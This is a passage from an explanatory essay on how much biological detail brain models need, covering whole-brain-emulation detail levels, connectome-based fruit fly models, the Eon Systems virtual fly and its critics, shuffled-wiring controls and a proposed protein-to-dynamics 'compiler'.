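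The disagreement about the body is easier to decide. Brunton has argued for modeling nervous systems together with the bodies they control, and The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* gives the reason, which is that brains and bodies evolved together. An animal's movements change what it senses next. When the stripes kept slipping past, the zebrafish in the forecasting contest swam harder, which changed how the stripes moved and therefore the activity in its brain. A network trained only on the recording has to model the effects of the fish's own swimming as just more patterns in the data.

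With enough recordings, a purely neural model might in principle learn those patterns too. But the effect of a movement depends on attention, hunger, the state of the muscles and the animal's past, and nobody can record every combination. Adding a body to the model supplies much of this from mechanics. The body probably matters very little for explaining the activity of a macaque's face cells as it looks quietly at a screen, but it seems hard to explain how a fish holds its place in a stream without including the body.

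## 2024 to 2026: turning wiring diagrams into working models

Modellers who start from a wiring diagram create one unit for each neuron, connect the units as the diagram shows, and then decide how much of a real neuron's behaviour each unit should reproduce. By contrast, a network trained on recordings can predict a brain's activity without containing anything that corresponds to a particular neuron. Since 2024 modellers have been able to try the wiring-diagram approach on the whole brain of an adult fly, but people had been guessing how much detail would be enough for years before that.

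### From computation down to molecules

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on copying a person's brain into a computer so that the copy would behave like the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a scale of possible levels of detail for such a copy, adapted from one that John Fiala proposed at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds more detail.

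| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1. Computation | Information and the operations on it, with no neurons |
| 2. Brain regions | What each region does and which regions connect |
| 3. Groups of neurons | The average activity of each group |
| 4. Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
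| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Cell interior | Where those complexes are |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Modeling the brain at a lower level takes more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Physicists know how molecules interact, whereas nobody can yet write down what most brain regions compute.

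Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that modellers can leave out the detail below some level, because the finer events affect the coarser ones only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. They called this scale separation. For example, a physicist can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, but a forecast of turbulent water has to include both small and large eddies, because the small ones change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the brain lacks scale separation, nobody will be able to copy one.

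In an informal poll, most participants thought that a copy would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that at least the first copies might need level 8 or 9. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing the differences between people's brains, but expected that a full account of ion channels and the chemistry inside cells would require level 6 or lower. The poll recorded the opinions of only a dozen or so guests, but people later used it as data. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, which cited the workshop, set the required level at random around detailed electrophysiology.

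The proteome is level 7, so most participants chose levels just above it. The DNA sequence is not one of the levels. But level 5 includes the types of ion channel in each cell, so anyone who chose level 5 or 6 thought that a copy would need the amounts of some proteins and could leave out the rest. This is a version of the measurement claim.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not think that copying the brain would require an explanation of how it works, or necessarily provide one. A modeller needs a list of the parts and a rule for how each part responds from moment to moment, and could have both without learning how they produce intelligence. Jonas and Kording later had both for the microchip they studied, but their analysis did not adequately explain how it processed information.

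### A fly's brain made of identical neurons

The simplest model at level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces the whole cell to one voltage, v, which follows the equation

τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + g

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, g is the total input from other neurons, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v returns to v₀. Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input of 6 millivolts never makes the neuron fire, because the voltage levels off 6 millivolts above rest. An input of 10 millivolts makes it fire after about 24 milliseconds. The equation leaves out sodium channels, the neuron's branches and its chemistry.

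*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) used this kind of neuron to model the entire FlyWire map of the female fly's brain. When a model neuron fires, it changes the input to every neuron it contacts in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The change is positive or negative depending on the firing neuron's predicted transmitter.

The team filled in everything else by assumption. Every neuron had the same threshold and leak, and every synapse had the same strength wherever it was on the cell. The model had no gap junctions or neuropeptides, and no neurons fired until the experimenters stimulated the model. The team had only the shared synaptic strength left to choose, and set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a feeding motor neuron fire strongly.

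This crude model made several correct predictions. When the team activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the neurons that responded included some that respond to tastes in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The team then activated the model's feeding-region neurons one type at a time to predict which would make motor neurons fire, and confirmed the predictions by activating the same neurons with light in living flies. The model also correctly predicted how several tastes interact. When the team stimulated the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons, this activated a small set of neurons that earlier researchers had identified as the antenna-cleaning circuit.

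These results are good evidence against the claim that genes and proteins have to come first, because the model used only one molecular fact about each neuron, its transmitter. But the evidence is narrower than "whole brain" suggests, because extending the mouthparts after tasting sugar and wiping off dust are reflexes with short routes from sense to muscle. In such circuits, the connections probably matter much more than each neuron's exact excitability. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted which neurons take part, and their model would make the same prediction for a hungry fly and a full one.

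### Using a task to find the missing numbers

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, about 45,000 neurons of some 64 types, without assuming that all neurons are alike. The wiring diagram determined which types connect, at what distance across the eye and with how many synapses. That left 734 unknown numbers for the physiology, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong each kind of synapse is. Neurons of the same type shared the same values, so there were far fewer unknowns than neurons.

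The team set the 734 numbers by training the network, not by measuring them. They fed it clips from an animated film and adjusted the numbers until a decoder could work out from the network's activity how each part of the picture was moving. The training used no recordings from flies, but the trained network agreed with published recordings from dozens of experiments. For example, it correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 respond to movement in particular directions.

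So a wiring diagram and a good guess about what a circuit is for can sometimes take the place of molecular measurements. This is close to what Marr recommended, because the modellers started from the problem the fly has to solve. But this approach does not always lead to one answer. Of the 50 networks the team trained, one group had the cell type T4c preferring motion in one direction, and another had it preferring the opposite direction. The groups' average errors were 5.297 and 5.316, so performance on the task barely distinguished them, although at most one can be right about the fly. Prinz and colleagues found the same degeneracy in lobster circuits. Recordings from real T4c cells were needed to determine which direction was correct.

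The method also depends on knowing what task the circuit performs. Detecting motion is a plausible guess for a circuit full of motion detectors, but nobody can yet name a task with that much confidence for most of the fly's brain or nearly all of a mammal's.

### A virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand, stops to clean its antennae, finds some banana and eats it. Dots arranged in the shape of a brain flicker beside the fly. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts.

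Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team joined existing models. Shiu, who worked on the project, had built the brain model. The body came from NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that another group had made from X-ray scans. The two models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust collects on the fly, the program activates touch-sensitive neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

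These signals go to control programs that had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies, and those programs work out what each joint should do. A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons and controls its joints with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, none of which are in the model. Eon Systems compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the wiring diagram influences only when and where the fly goes, not how it walks.

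The most damaging objection, from *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), is that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the whole brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers would turn even random signals into fly-like behaviour. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants modellers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

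Lifelike movement in a simulated animal is poor evidence that the simulation works like a real brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks, flies and uses vision to steer. Its controller is an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies' movements, without a wiring diagram.

Some of the activity shown in Eon's video comes from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, and the company concedes that this part is "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. It also acknowledges that the team chose by hand how strongly a descending neuron's firing should affect the body, and that the results do not prove that structure alone can account for everything a fly does. This detailed account was honest, but far fewer people will have read it than saw the announcement.

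Eon's fly cannot learn because its brain model sets the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the wiring diagram and never changes it. This amounts to setting η, the learning rate in Hebb's rule, to zero. If the virtual fly got a shock every time it smelled banana, it would keep walking towards the banana. Adding a learning rule would be easy, but the wiring diagram doesn't show how fast each kind of synapse changes, which other signals it needs in order to change, or how many cells of each type respond to a smell, so the modellers would have to choose these.

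### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

A fairer test of a wiring diagram is to run the same model twice, once with the real connections and once with them shuffled. If the shuffled version does just as well, the details of the real wiring did not matter for that result.

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, ran this test on the brain of a fly larva. The model had 2,825 identical neurons, with no settings fitted for any of them. The 1,000 shuffled versions kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and the total strength of its outgoing ones, but changed which neurons it connected to. The real network amplified signals about as much as the shuffled ones, but when a few input neurons were active, activity stayed within about a fifth of its neurons, against two-thirds in the shuffled networks. The exact wiring also gave an unusually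 large influence to the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells.

Therianos makes no claim about activity in a living larva. The model avoids tuning, but treating every neuron as identical is an assumption about physiology that real larvae surely violate. Most modellers do tune their settings, and how they do so can determine the result.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared three ways of choosing the settings that a wiring diagram leaves out:

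- **Shared settings.** The modeller adjusts the model until it works with the real wiring, then runs the shuffled wiring with the same settings. This is the usual practice.
- **Separate tuning.** The modeller searches for the best settings for each wiring and compares the best results.
- **Tuning within measured limits.** The modeller does the same but considers only settings that agree with independent measurements from real flies.

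Shared settings favour the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. The modeller keeps a group of settings because the real wiring did well with them, and in some of those it did well by luck. If the two wirings are equally good on average, and their scores follow a bell curve, the real wiring will appear to lead by

σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is how much the scores vary, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ depends on how hard the test is to pass. If half of all settings pass, λ is about 0.8, and if only one in ten passes, it is about 1.75. Liu checked this by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with another. The fake real wiring came out ahead on average in all six comparisons, by between 0.015 and 0.18.

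The most striking result came from a model of the fly's mushroom body, where about 5,000 neurons called Kenyon cells respond to smells. Each smell activates a small fraction of them. Kenyon cells connect to 96 output neurons that influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. When a smell comes with a reward or a punishment, dopamine reaches some of the output neurons and weakens their synapses from the active Kenyon cells. The model learned 60 smells one after another, each randomly paired with reward or punishment. Its score was the proportion it still got right at the end, where guessing gives 0.5. Liu tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured settings.

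The shuffled versions gave each Kenyon cell the output connections of another. Here is the lead of the real wiring over its shuffled rivals, with two other tests for comparison:

| Shuffled version | Shared settings | Separate tuning | Within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of Kenyon cells shuffled | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Reward and punishment dopamine mixed | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
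| Compass circuit rewired | +0.72 | +0.61 | No measurements |

The first row depends almost entirely on the share of active Kenyon cells that are α′β′, one of three main subtypes, which makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In the real wiring, each subtype has its own pattern of outputs, and those of the α′β′ cells contribute less than average to memory in this model, so the real wiring does worse as their share of the active cells rises. Shuffling mixes up the subtypes' outputs, so the shuffled wiring does equally well whichever subtype is active. The real wiring does better than the shuffled wiring when α′β′ cells are less than about 15% of the active cells, and worse when they are more than about 22%.

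Physiologists had already reported that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. When Liu applied this measured limit, the lead of 0.09 became a deficit of 0.09. The problem did not appear with the other two methods because searching for settings that make the real wiring work favors those with few active α′β′ cells. In a second run with new settings and predictions written down beforehand, the lead was 0.12 under shared settings and the deficit was 0.07 within measured limits.

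This does not mean that a fly would remember better with scrambled connections. Ivy Chan and colleagues had used calcium imaging to measure how many cells of each subtype respond to a smell. They found about 10% of the αβ cells, 7% of the γ cells and 30% of the α′β′ cells. With the numbers of cells in the wiring diagram, that gives

0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489 + 0.30 × 917 ≈ 177 + 174 + 275 = 626

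active cells, of which 275, or 44%, are α′β′. When Liu set the share between 34% and 50%, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 combinations of settings, and its average score was 0.51. Real flies learn smells perfectly well, so something is wrong or missing in the model. It could be a kind of inhibition that acts differently on each subtype, or a mistake about what the α′β′ cells' output neurons do, or the imaging conditions may not match the learning task.

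The other two results in the table are more secure. A fly has separate groups of dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and mixing up their targets harmed learning under all three methods. None of the 200 combinations favoured the mixed version. The neurons in the compass circuit act as if arranged in a ring, and a bump of activity moves around the ring to match the direction the fly is facing. Liu gave a model of 155 of these neurons a heading, switched off the input, and checked whether the bump stayed put. It did in 42% of 400 combinations of settings with the real wiring, and in none with the circuit rewired at random. Nobody has measurements that would limit the settings for the compass, so this result has passed two of the three tests.

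Liu also tested the visual model with a version that should have been as good as the original. Reversing the direction of every connection across the eye produces a network that handles an upside-down film exactly as the original handles the film the right way up. If the decoder is reversed too, the network's error comes within about 0.07 of the original's. But with the original settings and decoder, the reversed network did worse than one with scrambled connections, for all 50 of the networks that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained. Further training did not reliably correct this ranking, because it started from settings that suited the original.

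These results weaken the popular argument that a real wiring diagram must matter if a model does better with it than with a shuffled one. They also show how to strengthen the argument. Some conclusions about the fly hold under every reasonable choice of settings, and Liu found that fixing any other single setting would have reversed none of the conclusions.

The evidence only partly supports the measurement claim. The model's result on memory depended on a number that is not in the wiring diagram. Proteins largely determine that number, since they make one kind of cell more excitable than another. But Chan's group got it by filming cells, without counting any protein, so a researcher who can record from the cells may never need the molecular measurement.

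### Reading a neuron's settings from its proteins

Nobody can make such recordings for most neurons in a large brain. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose to do without them. They make the strongest form of the measurement claim, that researchers who measure enough of the right molecules in dead tissue can work out what the living neurons would have done. Kording had earlier shown with the microchip how little a complete parts list explains. The 25 proponents also include Philip Shiu, Patrick Mineault and Seth Grant, whose group sorted a billion synapses by their proteins.

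The proposed program is called a compiler, after the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Its input would be images of preserved tissue, detailed enough to show every synapse and branch, with labels on important proteins such as receptors. It would also receive details such as the species and brain region. Its output would be the numbers that a simulation needs for each synapse and each stretch of a neuron, including how much current flows, how quickly it rises and falls, how it changes with use and how much it varies by chance. Each number would be given as a range of likely values, with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

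A machine-learning program would have to learn this translation from examples. For each example, researchers would stimulate a living synapse or neuron in several ways, for instance with light or drugs, and record its responses. They would then preserve the same tissue, label its proteins and image it. Kording and colleagues think useful training data would cover hundreds of types and states of synapses and cells, each under several conditions.

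No large dataset yet combines wiring, molecular data and measurements of the currents at individual synapses. FlyWire maps the wiring but lacks most of the molecular data. MICrONS has wiring and recordings from the same mouse, but little molecular data and no measurements of synaptic currents. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse already predicts a substantial part of its strength in some types of cell. Proponents cite AlphaFold as their main precedent because it succeeded once biologists had built a large, standard collection of protein structures and agreed on a test.

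They think the timing is right because imaging is getting cheaper much faster than recording. By their rough figures, a dollar bought about a hundred times as many data points from expansion microscopy in 2024 as in 2015, whereas the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles only about every seven years. Recordings would be needed only to train the compiler. After that, anyone with a suitable image could run it on tissue that nobody had ever recorded from.

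Kording and colleagues suggest testing the compiler first on the retina, because experimenters know its cell types well, can control exactly what light goes in, and can record the spikes that come out. If the compiler cannot turn images of a retina into a model that responds correctly, in the proponents' words "the program fails." They also propose checking whether adding proteins to the known wiring diagram of *C. elegans* improves predictions, which would directly test the measurement claim. If the predictions did not improve, the proteins would have added no information beyond what was already in the wiring and the recordings used to train the model.

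A failure could be hard to recognise, though, because the proponents could always blame too little training data or too few labelled proteins. They acknowledge this and want scientists to agree on tests and scores before anyone announces results. The compiler should predict the responses of individual synapses, then whole cells, then circuits, at each level including responses to drugs or stimulation not used in its training.

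They also explain why it might not work. Preserved tissue captures a single moment, but a neuron's excitability depends on its recent activity and on which neuromodulators are present. A protein may be present but inactive, because cells can switch it off by changing its chemical state, and the usual labels may miss this. Small errors in millions of synapses might cancel out or add up. A compiler trained on mice might fail on people.

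If it works, it will support the measurement claim but count against the prerequisite claim. The program would learn which protein patterns go with which electrical behaviour, without anyone needing to understand how one produces the other. Its output would summarise the effect of thousands of molecules in a few numbers, much as Brenner wanted to keep what a molecular device does and forget its structure. Kording and colleagues also expect to learn which molecules matter for which predictions.

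Eighteen years after the Oxford workshop guessed which biological details a faithful emulation needs, nobody yet knows the answer. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov and Shiu, call the question "central" and "unresolved". They say only experiments can answer it, and recommend starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly. Researchers would measure the wiring, molecules and activity of the same animal, build a detailed model, and find out which details it can do without.

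The answer may well differ for each behaviour. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studied how many neurons a simulated fly circuit needs to produce a walking rhythm. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough. The team had to keep the neurons that supply the input or drive the muscles, and these made up all but three of the 148. Removing any one of the other three stopped the rhythm. The team then changed the task, and of the 11 removable neurons that the search kept for at least one of the two tasks, it kept only three for both. This was a simulation, and the fly itself may need many more neurons. But if the necessary neurons change from one task to another, the necessary proteins probably do too.
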